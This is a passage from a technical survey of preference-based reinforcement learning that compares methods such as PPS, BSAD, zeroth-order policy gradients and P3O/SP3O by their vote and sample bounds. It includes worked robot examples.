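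Losses from mistakes add up with the same weights. If misleading votes made the robot keep working at step 2 with a low battery, it would lose 0.40 in the 20 percent of episodes that reach this state, or 0.08 on average. If it sprinted at step 2 with a charged battery, it would lose an average of 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.208.

### Working backward from the last step

Preference-based Policy Search (PPS), by Xu and colleagues, works backwards from the last step. When it compares actions at one step, it has already chosen the policy for all later steps, so it visits each state only once. This order also limits the damage from mistakes at later steps, because choices at earlier steps take them into account. Suppose PPS has wrongly chosen sprinting for the battery robot at step 2 when charged. At step 1, cruising is then worth 1.94 and sprinting 2.00, so it chooses sprinting. The result is 0.148 below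 the best value, whereas cruising would have been 0.208 below.

In each state, PPS runs a dueling bandit algorithm until it finds an action that no other action beats by more than a set margin. To get within ε of the best value, PPS allows an error of ε/H in each state. The identity shows that this is enough, with the policy PPS found as the old policy and the best policy as the new one. At each of the H steps, the best policy's action is better by at most ε/H on average, so the total shortfall is at most ε.

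The bandit algorithm uses win rates rather than values, so Xu and colleagues need an assumption that connects the two. They assume there is a constant C₀ > 0 such that whenever one policy's value from some state exceeds another's by x, its segments win with probability at least 1/2 + C₀x. This holds for a linear link, and also when transitions are deterministic and every voter picks the better segment with the same probability above one half. It fails whenever skewed returns make the better policy's segments lose most comparisons.

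Under logistic voting, the battery robot's comparisons satisfy the assumption with C₀ ≈ 0.245, close to the logistic curve's slope of 1/4 at zero. The last column gives the number of comparisons that is enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, for the majority to be right with at least 95 percent probability.

| Step and battery | Better action | Value difference | Share of votes | Comparisons needed |
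|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, charged | sprint | 0.30 | 57.4% | 270 |
| 3, low | keep working | 0.30 | 57.4% | 270 |
| 2, charged | cruise | 0.26 | 56.4% | 370 |
| 2, low | recharge | 0.40 | 59.9% | 150 |
| 1, charged | cruise | 0.15 | 53.6% | 1,130 |

The total is about 2,190 comparisons, more than half of them for the decision where a mistake loses the least value per visit. PPS would need many more because it isn't given the differences in advance. With ε = 0.3, it has to be able to detect a difference of 0.1 in every state, which takes about 2,400 comparisons per state, or 12,000 in all.

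For the general bounds, Xu and colleagues scale rewards so that all values lie between 0 and 1. They count the same situation at different steps as different states, with S states in total and A actions. With an efficient bandit algorithm, PPS finds a policy within ε of the best, with probability 1 − δ, using on the order of

(H²SA/ε²) · log(S/δ) comparisons

and H times as many steps in the simulator. The factor H² comes from the allowance, since detecting a margin of ε/H takes about (H/ε)² votes. Any method needs at least on the order of SA/ε² comparisons and HSA/ε² steps, so the upper and lower bounds on comparisons differ by a factor of H².

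This result also requires strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x's margin over z must be at least as large as both x's margin over y and y's margin over z. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) object that the method relies on a bandit algorithm that works only for certain preference structures. They also note that Xu and colleagues do not prove their method uses as few samples as possible.

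### When the agent has to find its own way to a state

PPS needs a simulator that can place the agent in any state. Xu and colleagues also give a version that works without one, Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS). For each target state, PEPS sets an artificial reward of 1 for arriving there and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to learn to reach it, which requires no votes. Each time the agent arrives, it tries one of the two actions being compared and then follows the policy already chosen for the later steps, so each comparison requires two arrivals. PEPS can ignore any state that no policy reaches with probability above ε/(2S), because mistakes in all such states together reduce the policy's value by at most ε/2.

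The guarantee for PEPS has two versions. In the first, the bandit algorithm works to the same accuracy in every state. In the second, it uses however many visits each state gets, so it is more accurate in states that are easier to reach. The next table gives the leading terms for ten steps, 100 states, five actions and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| | Comparisons | Steps in the environment |
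|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 50 thousand | 500 thousand |
| PPS, with a simulator | 5 million | 50 million |
| PEPS, equal accuracy | 5 million | 5 trillion |
| PEPS, accuracy by ease of access | 50 million | 5 trillion |

The second version is meant to save steps, but at ε = 0.1 it takes about as many as the first and needs ten times as many votes. Both versions include a term S⁴AH³/ε for learning to reach the states, which accounts for nearly all of the 5 trillion steps. The saving becomes substantial only when ε is below about 1/S, or 0.01 in this example.

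### Stopping early and comparing batches

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) modifies this approach. Its algorithm, Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD), stops comparing actions in a state as soon as the best one is clear, and it has people compare batches of segments.

BSAD also works backward. For each state at the current step, it keeps a confidence interval for the probability that one action beats another, for every pair of actions. It picks an action that may still be the best and the opponent that looks most likely to beat it. It collects D segments for each, and a human judges which batch has the higher average return. A state is finished when one action's intervals against all other actions lie above one half. When all states at a step are finished, BSAD moves one step earlier. Meanwhile, an exploration rule steers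 the agent towards states it has seldom visited.

Let g be the amount by which the best action's probability of winning a batch comparison exceeds one half, and let p be the highest probability with which any policy can reach the state. If g is positive everywhere, BSAD finds the exact best policy with high probability. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of episodes is at most on the order of

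Σₕ S A³ h² D log(1/δ) / min (g·p)²,

where the minimum is over all states and all inferior actions at step h. Here S counts the states at a single step. This bound is instance-dependent, which means that it shrinks when the task at hand is easy. PPS and PEPS have only worst-case bounds.

Zhang and colleagues show the effect of D on a small problem. One action always earns 1. The other earns 10 with probability 0.1 and slightly less than 1 otherwise, so it is better on average but usually loses a single comparison. Their simulated judge always picks the batch with the higher average. The better action's batch therefore wins whenever it contains at least one 10, which has probability 1 − 0.9^D. Since the bound grows with D/g², we can work out how the number of episodes should depend on D:

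| Segments per batch (D) | Better action wins | D/g² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | none is enough |
| 4 | 34% | none is enough |
| 7 | 52% | 14,900 |
| 10 | 65% | 437 |
| 24 | 92% | 136 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 400 |

The experiments followed the same pattern. With batches of two or four, BSAD settled on the worse action. With larger batches, it found the better one, and the number of episodes it needed fell and then rose as D grew.

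In theory, a batch size of 8B²/Δ² is always enough, where B is the largest possible return and Δ is the smallest value difference between the best action and any other. By Hoeffding's inequality, the batch from the worse action then has the higher average with probability at most e⁻⁴, or about 2 percent. For this problem the formula gives about 990, although seven segments are enough for the better action to win a majority. Nobody would know in advance that seven is enough, because Δ depends on returns that people never state.

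Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is almost no harder than learning from rewards, apart from factors that depend on the number of actions and steps. With D set by the formula, the number of episodes grows as B²/Δ², much as it does with rewards. But this conclusion depends on the judge being perfectly sharp, because large batches push g close to one half only in that case. For logistic voters and a small Δ, g stays near Δ/4 however large the batches are, and the same calculation gives growth of B²/Δ⁴. The extra factor of 1/Δ² is 100 when Δ is 0.1. Comparing single segments would avoid most of this increase, but only when returns are not skewed enough to make the vote favor the worse action.

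The factor 1/p² also makes the bound much larger when a state is hard to reach. A state that the agent can reach in at most one episode in 100 raises the bound 10,000-fold, although by the identity a mistake there lowers the policy's value by at most one hundredth of the advantage lost. BSAD cannot skip such a state because it searches for the exact best policy, while PEPS can neglect it if ε is large enough.

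### States that never come back

All these methods need to visit the same state many times. A simulator allows this, but a physical robot that has knocked over a stack of boxes cannot return to the state before they fell.

Asking for a comparison can also change what happens next. For example, when a recommender system shows a user two items to learn which one they prefer, seeing the pair may affect what the user does afterwards. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) studies this case. People compare only the two items shown, and the system scores each item by its chance of beating a random opponent, so the comparisons do not estimate differences in future return. Over T episodes of H steps each, with S states and K items, the smallest achievable total loss compared with the best fixed policy grows as (H³SK)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to logarithms. If the displayed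 pair did not affect the next state, the loss would be smaller by a factor of H^(1/3), which is 2 for an eight-step episode. The loss is larger because the most informative comparisons may lead to bad states for the rest of the episode.

The number of states is usually the most serious obstacle. A robot that describes its surroundings with 30 yes-or-no features can distinguish about a billion states. With five actions and ε = 0.1, the lower bound SA/ε² is more than 500 billion comparisons. Comparisons in one state provide no information about any other, even a nearly identical one. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that methods that fit a reward function may need fewer samples because they get more information from each observation. For example, a model that has learned the reward for sprinting can use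 it at every step.

The classifiers of Fürnkranz and colleagues do extend preferences to similar states, but the guarantee of improvement is then lost. By the identity, improvement depends on whether the new actions are better in the states that the new policy visits, but the classifiers were trained on states sampled beforehand. If the new policy reaches other states, it may act there on predictions that no comparison has tested.

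## Improving a policy by perturbing its parameters

Comparing actions state by state stops working when the agent almost never visits the same state twice. The zeroth-order policy gradient (ZPG) of Zhang and Ying instead compares a policy with a slightly perturbed copy, estimates the difference in their values, and uses that difference to estimate the gradient. "Zeroth-order" means the method needs only value differences, not derivatives.

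### From a value difference to a gradient

Let v be a random direction of length 1 in the d-dimensional space of parameters. For a small perturbation distance μ,

V(π_{θ+μv}) − V(π_θ) ≈ μ⟨∇V, v⟩,

where ⟨∇V, v⟩ is the slope of the value in the direction v. To turn this number into a vector, we multiply it by v and average over all directions. The product of two different coordinates of v averages to zero, because each is positive as often as negative. The squares of the d coordinates always add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. The average of ⟨∇V, v⟩v is therefore ∇V/d, and we have to multiply by d/μ to recover the gradient:

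∇V ≈ average over v of (d/μ) · [V(π_{θ+μv}) − V(π_θ)] · v.

For the warehouse robot at θ = (0, 0), the exact gradient is (0.025, 0.050). The direction (0.6, 0.8) with μ = 0.5 gives a value difference of 0.0301, so the estimate is (2/0.5) × 0.0301 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.072, 0.096). The perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) gives a difference of 0.0021 and the estimate (−0.007, 0.005). The average of the two estimates, (0.033, 0.051), is close to the gradient, although neither estimate is close on its own.

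The average of the estimate over all directions equals the gradient of a smoothed value, the mean of V over all parameters within distance μ of θ. If the gradient of V changes by at most L per unit of distance, the smoothed value differs from V by at most Lμ²/2. A smaller μ is therefore always better if we know the value differences exactly.

### ZPG, line by line

Each update of ZPG has five steps:

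1. Draw a direction v of length 1 at random.
2. Form the altered policy with parameters θ + μv.
3. Estimate the value difference between the two policies from N pairs of trajectories with M votes each, as described earlier for a known link function.
4. Estimate the gradient as ĝ = (d/μ) · (estimated value difference) · v.
5. Replace θ with θ + αĝ, where α is the learning rate.

Each update moves the parameters along v if the altered policy looks better, and a long way if it looks much better. If the altered policy looks worse, the parameters move in the opposite direction. The next update uses a new direction and new votes.

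Perturbing every parameter of a large network at once takes a lot of memory. A block-coordinate version, ZBCPG, picks K of the d parameters at random and moves each up or down by μ/√K, so the perturbation still has length μ. In Zhang and Ying's grid experiment, the policy had 100 parameters, one for each of four actions in each of 25 cells, and ZBCPG perturbed the 20 parameters of five cells at a time.

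Their text multiplies this estimate by d/(Kμ), but their pseudo-code multiplies it by d/μ. The correct factor is d/μ, because ZBCPG picks each coordinate with probability K/d and a picked coordinate of the direction vector has square 1/K, so the average square is 1/d, as for a random unit vector. The factor d/(Kμ) would be right if each picked coordinate moved by the full μ. With K = 20, using d/(Kμ) in ZBCPG makes every update 20 times too short, which a larger learning rate can correct.

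ZBCPG also lets several workers perturb separate blocks of parameters at once. If five workers share a panel of 1,000 people, each pair gets only 200 votes, and the bias in its estimated return gap grows about fivefold.

### Adding a KL penalty

ZPG can also include the KL penalty that DPO starts from, for example to preserve what a language model learned in pre-training. The goal is then to maximize V(π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref), and step 4 uses the difference in this whole quantity. Only the value part needs votes, because the agent can compute the KL part from its own trajectories by summing log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] over the steps of each trajectory and averaging over trajectories.

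If the robot's current policy is also the reference, the altered copy from the example above has a KL divergence of 0.017 from it. With β = 1, the copy's advantage shrinks from 0.030 to 0.013, and with β = 2 it becomes slightly negative. Votes measure value only in units of the voters' noise, so β must be in those units too. If the voters are less noisy, the same β gives a weaker penalty relative to the measured advantage.

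ZPG's policies fluctuated more than those of the methods Zhang and Ying compared it with, so they expect the penalty to steady training, but they did not test this. Too strong a penalty can keep the agent from reaching the best policy.

### How far to perturb

In ordinary zeroth-order optimization, a computer can evaluate the function directly, so μ can be tiny. Votes give only an estimate of the value difference, and its bias may not shrink with μ. Step 4 multiplies that bias by d/μ. With d = 100, a bias of 0.001 becomes an error of length 1 in the gradient estimate when μ = 0.1, and of length 10 when μ = 0.01.

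Some of this error cancels over many updates. If voters always lean slightly towards the altered policy, the error in each update points along v, and these errors average out because v and −v are equally likely. They do not average out if the voters' bias depends on the direction of v.

Chance differences between runs cause a similar problem. Suppose d = 100 and the gradient has length 1. The slope along a random direction is then typically about 1/√100 = 0.1, so with μ = 0.1 the value difference is about 0.01. If returns have a standard deviation of 2, the gap between two independent runs has variance 2² + 2² = 8. Bringing the standard error down to 0.01 takes

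N = 8/0.01² = 80,000 pairs,

even if we know every return gap exactly. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of μ. The third column gives the largest possible effect of curvature, Lμ²/2, for L = 1.

| μ | Typical value difference | Largest effect of curvature | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 8,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 80,000 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 800 |

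Eight hundred pairs are enough to measure the difference at μ = 1, but that difference may be a poor guide to the slope at θ. Zhang and Ying's theory sets μ² to the larger of 9√(log M/M) and 4H/(L√(dN)), so more votes and more pairs allow a smaller perturbation. In practice nobody knows L, and Zhang and Ying tuned μ by trial and error.

### Why ZPG converges

The proof follows the value from one update to the next. Leaving aside the small difference between V and its smoothed version, the argument runs as follows:

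1. An update raises the value by at least α⟨∇V, ĝ⟩ − (L/2)α²‖ĝ‖². The first part is progress up the slope, and the second is the most that curvature can take away.
2. Without bias, ⟨∇V, ĝ⟩ averages ‖∇V‖². Bias in the votes can reduce this by about (2dL/μ)√(log M/M) · ‖∇V‖.
3. The average of ‖ĝ‖² is at most 6d‖∇V‖² plus terms for curvature, vote noise and luck. The factor d appears because each estimate puts all its length into one random direction. With the learning rate α = 1/(12dL), the 6d‖∇V‖² part costs only a quarter of the progress.
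4. When the gradient is large, progress grows with ‖∇V‖² and the damage from bias only with ‖∇V‖, so progress wins. When the gradient is small, the damage is small too, at most 32d²L² log M/(μ²M) per unit of learning rate.
5. Values lie between 0 and H, so total progress over T updates cannot exceed H. The squared gradient must therefore be small on average.

Step 4 allows the method to use a moderate μ. With the tiny μ of ordinary zeroth-order optimization and without the split in step 4, the bound would contain a term of order √(T/M), which is small only if the number of votes per pair, M, is much larger than the number of updates, T.

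The theorem applies to a policy π_R that we pick at random from the T policies of the training run. Treating L as a constant,

E‖∇V(π_R)‖² = O( Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N ).

The term Hd/T comes from climbing in random directions, and it would remain even with exact value differences. The term with M comes from estimating each preference probability with a limited number of votes, and the term with N comes from the randomness of individual trajectories. ZBCPG has the same rate. Its proof tracks the value itself, because block perturbations have no simple smoothed value.

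### The number of votes in theory

To make the squared gradient at most ε, each of the three terms has to be of order ε. Ignoring logarithms, this requires

- T of order Hd/ε,
- M of order d⁴/ε²,
- N of order H²d³/ε².

Multiplying them gives Zhang and Ying's total of (d⁸H³/ε⁵) log(d/ε) votes. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the number of votes needed by 256. Halving the length of the gradient means dividing ε by 4, which multiplies the number of votes by about 1,000.

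For the grid experiment's 100 parameters and 20 steps, with ε = 1, the formula gives 8 × 10¹⁹ votes, ignoring constants. The experiment used a billion simulated votes. At its settings (T, N and M all 1,000) and with L = 1, the theorem limits the squared gradient to about 97,000. However, a value that stays between 0 and 20 and has L = 1 cannot have a squared gradient above 2LH = 40, so the theorem's limit adds no information at these settings. Assuming L = 1 already favors the theorem, because the same constant must also bound the slope of the inverse link.

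Much of the factor d⁸ comes from loose bounds in the proof. Zhang and Ying allow the gradients of V and the smoothed value to differ by μLd/2. But the smoothed gradient is an average of true gradients within distance μ, so the two can differ by at most μL. They also multiply the bias by d/μ, although over random directions the bias can shift the average estimate by at most √d/μ times its size. With these two tighter bounds, the same argument gives d⁵H³/ε⁵. This reduces the total for the grid by a factor of a million, to 8 × 10¹³ votes, which is still far too many for any human panel.

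The dependence on d is also a worst case. The value lost to curvature in a random move depends on the average curvature over all directions, but the proof assumes the largest curvature in every direction. If the value curves in only ten of 100 directions, the loss is about a tenth as large and the learning rate can be higher. Zhang and Ying make a similar point about large networks, citing MeZO, a method that fine-tunes language models without computing derivatives.

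### Many noisy updates instead of one accurate one

An update can be useful without an accurate estimate of the value difference. In the example with 80,000 pairs, even a perfect estimate would give the slope in only one direction out of 100. We could instead use the same pairs to make many rough estimates in different directions.

With d = 100 and μ = 0.1, the average squared length of the gradient estimate is

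(d/μ)² · (0.01² + 8/N) = 100 + 8,000,000/N.

With L = 1 and a gradient of length 1, the best learning rate is one divided by this number, and the expected gain is half the learning rate. The table shows three ways to use 80,000 pairs, assuming the return gaps are unbiased.

| Pairs per update | Updates | Best learning rate | Total expected gain in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
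| 1,000 | 80 | 0.00012 | 0.0049 |
| 1 | 80,000 | 0.000000125 | 0.0050 |

A single pair almost always gives a very inaccurate value difference, and nearly half of the 80,000 updates make the policy worse. But the errors point in random directions and largely cancel, while the small average improvement accumulates. The total gain is twice that of the single accurate update. Using one pair per update instead of 1,000 adds almost nothing to the gain, and 80 updates are much easier to organise than 80,000 if people have to vote before each one.

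The argument applies to noise but not to bias, because a bias that depends on the direction also adds up. So when each update uses few pairs, it is still important to correct the estimated return gaps, for example by adding half a vote to each side. The gains in the table are small because μ is small. Tripling μ to 0.3 would make the gain from single-pair updates about nine times as large, as long as the slope stays roughly the same over that distance.

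### Updating with only the sign

Sign-SZPO, the method Zhang and Ying developed for unknown link functions, draws v from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every coordinate. A majority vote over N pairs of batches decides whether the altered policy is better, and the update is

θ ← θ + α·v if the altered policy wins, and θ ← θ − α·v if it loses.

The update does not divide by μ, so a small μ cannot produce a huge step. But the steps do not shrink as the gradient approaches zero, so the learning rate has to fall over time. In the theory, it is proportional to √(H/(dt)) at update t.

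If the vote always gave the right sign, an update would raise V by α|⟨∇V, v⟩| to first order. For normal v, this averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 times α‖∇V‖. Wrong signs slow progress but don't necessarily stop it. If the vote is right 60 percent of the time, regardless of the direction, 40 percent of the updates cancel another 40 percent, leaving a fifth of the progress. If it is right less than half the time, the policy gets worse.

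The theorem bounds the length of the gradient, not its square:

E‖∇V(π_R)‖ = Õ( √(Hd/T) + μd + (1/μ)·[ς⁻¹(√(2/N)) + ε\*_D] ),

where Õ hides logarithms, ς(x) = σ(x) − 1/2 as before, and the random choice of π_R favours policies from updates with a higher learning rate. The term μd comes from curvature, which can make the altered policy worse even though v points uphill. The term with N covers majorities that are wrong by chance. The last term contains ε\*_D, the value difference below which comparing batches of D trajectories may favour the worse policy.

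Both errors in the votes grow as μ shrinks, because closer policies are harder to tell apart. With the best μ, the bound becomes

√d · Õ( √(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε\*_D ),

where σ′(0) is the slope of the link function at zero. More updates and more votes do not reduce the last term. Unless ε\*_D is zero, as it is for a linear link, only larger batches do.

When v is drawn from a normal distribution, its length is about √d, so the parameters move by about μ√d. In the robot simulations, the network had about 6,000 parameters, and Zhang and Ying tuned μ to 0.03 for one robot and 0.3 for another, which moved the parameters by about 2.3 and 23. For each update, 101 simulated voters compared a single pair of trajectories, and the policies still improved over 1,000 updates. Zhang and Ying attribute this to the simulations being mostly deterministic, so luck plays little part. They also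 passed the directions to AdamW, a standard optimizer that keeps a running average of recent updates, so each step drew on many earlier votes.

### The two rates on one scale

ZPG's theorem bounds the squared length of the gradient, while Sign-SZPO's theorem bounds the length itself. To compare them, let ρ be the gradient length we want to reach, so ε = ρ² in ZPG's formulas. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, treats σ′(0) as a constant, and uses the general bound ε\*_D ≈ H/√D.

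| | ZPG | Sign-SZPO |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Hd/ρ² | Hd/ρ² |
| Pairs per update | H²d³/ρ⁴ | d²/ρ⁴ |
| Votes per pair | d⁴/ρ⁴ | 1 |
| Trajectories per batch | 1 | H²d²/ρ⁴ |
| Total votes | H³d⁸/ρ¹⁰ | Hd³/ρ⁶ |
| Total trajectories | H³d⁴/ρ⁶ | H³d⁵/ρ¹⁰ |

The number of updates is the same, even though Sign-SZPO discards the size of every value difference. Sign-SZPO seems to need far fewer votes in total, about 20 million compared with ZPG's 8 × 10¹⁹ for d = 100, H = 20 and ρ = 1. But each Sign-SZPO vote compares two batches of four million trajectories, so this reduction depends on a judge who can average millions of returns. Part of the difference also comes from ZPG's looser proof.

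With a linear link, single trajectories are enough, and Sign-SZPO needs on the order of H³d³/ρ⁶ votes. The extra factor of H² arises because the link's slope is at most 1/(2H).

ZPG can also work with the wrong link function. Zhang and Ying argue that the estimate still has the right sign, so ZPG behaves like Sign-SZPO with a learning rate that changes unpredictably. This argument holds for a single pair if the true and assumed links are both symmetric. With several pairs per update, a link of the wrong shape gives some gaps too much weight and others too little, so the average can have the wrong sign.

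### A network of agents

In a traffic system, each junction may have its own controller, which may be able to exchange data only with its neighbours. Dai and colleagues adapted ZPG to such networks. The agents share one goal, the discounted total reward averaged over all agents, but each has its own parameters and voters.

In every update, each agent perturbs its own parameters with independent normal noise. With unit-length perturbations, the agents would have to communicate across the whole network to agree on a common scale. All agents then run their current policies together and their perturbed policies together, N times each. The voters for agent i see H steps of agent i and of every agent within κ links of it. Agent i converts their votes into an average return gap and multiplies it by v_i/μ. This estimate doesn't need the factor d, because the square of a normal coordinate averages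 1.

The gap also contains the effects of the neighbours' perturbations. These are independent of v_i, so they average out over updates, but they make each estimate noisier.

Voters miss rewards that come after step H or go to distant agents. Dai and colleagues show that the resulting error in agent i's gradient is at most

BR · [(H + 1)γ^H + 2γ^(κ+1)] / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor, R the largest reward and B a limit on how strongly an agent's parameters affect the logarithm of its action probabilities. Distance matters less and less because an agent's action affects only its own next state directly and then spreads by at most one link per step. By the time it reaches an agent κ + 1 links away, discounting has reduced its weight by at least γ^(κ+1).

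Their main simulation has four agents in a chain, with γ = 0.9, H = 20 and κ = 1, which gives a bound of 417BR. Reducing the bound to BR would take about 94 steps and 56 links. The bound therefore implies that the error vanishes as H and κ grow, but it is too loose to be informative for a small network.

Apart from the truncation error, the squared gradient falls with the numbers of updates, pairs and votes much as in ZPG. Reaching ε again takes on the order of 1/ε⁵ votes per agent, up to logarithms. With a single agent, the total grows as d⁵, where d is the number of parameters, which matches the tighter count for ZPG. The theorem also requires a number of votes per pair that is exponential in R²/((1 − γ)²L_σ²), where L_σ is the steepest slope of the inverse link. This condition never matters, because the inverse link has to cover the full range of possible gaps while the vote share changes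 by at most 1, which makes L_σ large enough to keep the exponential below 2.

For each update, the main simulation used 500 pairs per agent and 1,000 votes per pair, or two million simulated votes in total. Dai and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained preference model could supply the votes instead of people. The votes would then be easier to collect, but this would bring back the problems of a reward model.

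### Where the updates stop

All these theorems assume that the gradient changes gradually, and they guarantee only a stationary policy, which can be far from the best. Suppose the warehouse robot starts by pushing the boxes almost every time it meets the blockage. The perimeter is then the better route, so the updates make the robot take the aisle less often. At θ = (−6, −4), it takes the aisle in 0.25 percent of runs and waits in 1.8 percent of blockages. This policy has value 1.600 and a gradient of length 0.0002, so it counts as stationary by almost any standard. The best policy, which takes the aisle and waits at every blockage, has value 1.9.

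Zhang and Ying expect convergence to the best policy under stronger conditions, such as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared size of the gradient to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the gap between the policy's value and the best value. The robot does not meet this condition, and Zhang and Ying doubt that such conditions hold in practice.

Neither ZPG nor Sign-SZPO includes a mechanism for seeking out unfamiliar behaviour. Dai and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every state and action has at least some fixed positive probability under all possible parameters. Their softmax policies violate this assumption, because large enough parameters can bring an action's probability arbitrarily close to zero.

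Zhang and Ying name the lack of exploration as a limitation of ZPG and suggest restricting each update so that the agent has to keep exploring. At θ = (−6, −4), the robot meets the blockage about once in 800 runs. Almost every pair therefore shows two identical trips around the perimeter, and voters' choices between identical trips contain no information about whether waiting is better than pushing.

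## Computing the update from log-probabilities instead of perturbations

ZPG treats the policy as a black box, so it perturbs all the parameters at random. Usually the agent has more information about the policy. If the policy is a neural network that outputs action probabilities, the agent can compute how each parameter affects the probability of each action it took. It then needs people's votes only to judge the trajectories.

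### The pairwise policy gradient

Define the score of a trajectory as the gradient of its log-probability. The transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so only the actions contribute:

u(τ) = Σₕ ∇log π_θ(aₕ|sₕ).

The average score is zero because the trajectory probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. The gradient of the value is ∇V = E[r(τ)u(τ)], the standard policy gradient behind methods such as PPO.

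That formula needs the return itself, which votes do not reveal. A pair of independent trajectories from the same policy solves the problem:

½E[(r₁ − r₂)(u₁ − u₂)] = ½(E[r₁u₁] + E[r₂u₂] − E[r₁u₂] − E[r₂u₁]) = ½(∇V + ∇V − 0 − 0) = ∇V.

The last two terms vanish because the trajectories are independent and the scores have mean zero. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) points out that the policy gradient is the covariance between return and score. The pair formula is the sample covariance for a sample of two. With two responses per prompt, the leave-one-out method in *Back to Basics* (2024), a paper on training language models, reduces to the same formula.

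For the warehouse robot at θ = (0, 0), the score for θ₁ is +1/2 for taking the aisle and −1/2 for taking the perimeter. The score for θ₂ is +1/2 for waiting and −1/2 for pushing. Suppose one run takes the aisle, meets the blockage and waits (return 1.8), and the other takes the perimeter (return 1.6). The scores differ by (1, 0.5), so this pair's estimate is ½ × 0.2 × (1, 0.5) = (0.10, 0.05). The average over all possible pairs is (0.025, 0.050), which is the exact gradient.

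### Which randomness remains

Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between action A, which returns 1, and action B, which returns 0. One parameter controls this choice, and 99 others control choices the agent never faces. The gradient is 0.25 for the first parameter and 0 for the rest.

The formula gives 0.5 for the first parameter if the two trajectories in a pair contain different actions, and 0 if they contain the same action. Each case occurs half the time, so the estimate is correct on average, with a variance of 0.0625. The other 99 entries are always zero. ZPG also perturbs the 99 irrelevant parameters, so even when the value difference is known exactly, its estimate has a total variance of 6.2, about 99 times as much.

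Luck in the returns adds noise to both methods. Han and Hu's variance formula, applied to a single pair, gives

½(E[(r − V)²‖u‖²] + Var(r) · E‖u‖²).

If luck gives each return a standard deviation of 2, this comes to 1.06, and 17 pairs reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient. ZPG would need 1.3 million pairs with μ = 1 and 128 million with μ = 0.1, because it multiplies the noise by d/μ. Computing the update from log-probabilities also avoids multiplying bias in the estimated return gaps by d/μ.

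The number of parameters matters only through the length of the score, but the number of steps now matters more. The score is a sum over all the actions in an episode, and each action's term is multiplied by the whole return gap, including the part that action did not affect. If each step contributes equally, the squared length of the score grows in proportion to H, and the variance of the returns usually grows too.

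Reusing trajectories in several pairs reduces the variance. In the example with luck, splitting ten trajectories into five separate pairs gives a variance of 0.21, while using all 45 possible pairs gives 0.11 but requires nine times as many comparisons. The agent knows the difference in scores before anyone votes, so it can save some votes by skipping pairs with identical scores, which contribute nothing.

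### P3O

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, turned the pair formula into a training method for language models, P3O. They treat a whole response as one action and compare two responses to the same prompt. To take several steps with the same responses, they weight each response y by w(y) = π_θ(y)/π_old(y), where π_old is the policy that produced it:

∇V = ½E[(r₁ − r₂) · w₁w₂ · (∇log π_θ(y₁) − ∇log π_θ(y₂))].

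A response that has become twice as likely gets twice the weight. Large weights make the estimate unstable, so P3O uses PPO's clipping, which sets a response's gradient to zero once its probability has moved far enough in the favoured direction. One version clips the two responses separately, and another clips the ratio between their probabilities.

The P3O paper's main argument against PPO is that its updates depend on the absolute level of reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves the preferences and P3O's updates unchanged, but it changes PPO's updates because PPO estimates advantages with a learned value function, whose initial guess is the same with or without the added 10.

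Assmus and colleagues list P3O among the methods without a reward model, but Wu and colleagues' experiments used a reward model to compute the gaps. With GPT-4 as the judge, P3O's answers won 57 percent of comparisons against PPO's. This result is evidence about the optimiser, but it doesn't show how well the method works with gaps estimated from votes.

### How SP3O uses segments

SP3O, the method of Assmus and colleagues, gets the gaps from votes on segments. It needs neither a reward model nor a critic (a learned value function). Each round has five steps:

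1. Run the current policy, which becomes the reference policy π_ref for this round, to produce a set of long trajectories.
2. Cut them into non-overlapping segments of L steps and draw pairs at random. A segment that starts t steps into its trajectory has weight γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor.
3. Have M people vote on each pair, and apply the inverse logistic function to the vote share. This gives the estimated gap D.
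4. Update the policy several times with the same pairs and gaps.
5. Make the updated policy the new reference, and start again with new trajectories and new votes.

The updates in step 4 rest on an estimate of a value difference. For whole trajectories drawn from π_ref, the value of the new policy minus that of the previous one is, apart from a small error from cutting off the episode, the average of D · W, where

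W = ∏ₖ [π_θ(a¹ₖ|s¹ₖ)/π_ref(a¹ₖ|s¹ₖ)] · [π_prev(a²ₖ|s²ₖ)/π_ref(a²ₖ|s²ₖ)].

The first ratio reweights the first trajectory to the new policy, and the second reweights the second trajectory to the policy before the latest update, so neither policy has to be run. SP3O applies the same expression to segments and clips the ratio at every step.

Only the first ratio depends on θ, so at the start of a round the derivative of D · W is D · u₁. Assmus and colleagues' implementation also includes every pair in reverse order, with gap −D. Averaging the derivatives for the two orders gives ½D(u₁ − u₂), which is the pairwise policy gradient.

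### Segments that start in different states

Wu and colleagues advise against comparing answers to different prompts, because adding a constant to one prompt's rewards can reverse the comparison. SP3O, however, compares segments with different starting states, and the pair formula shows why this can work. The formula multiplies the gap by each segment's score, which averages zero given the segment's starting state, so any part of the gap that depends only on where the segments started drops out of the expected gradient. For the same reason, people's correcting for only half of a head start does no harm on average.

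Head starts still add noise. In the two-action example, a head start with a standard deviation of 2 would raise the variance 17-fold, just as luck did. A very large head start also makes the votes unanimous, so the size of the gap can't be estimated from them.

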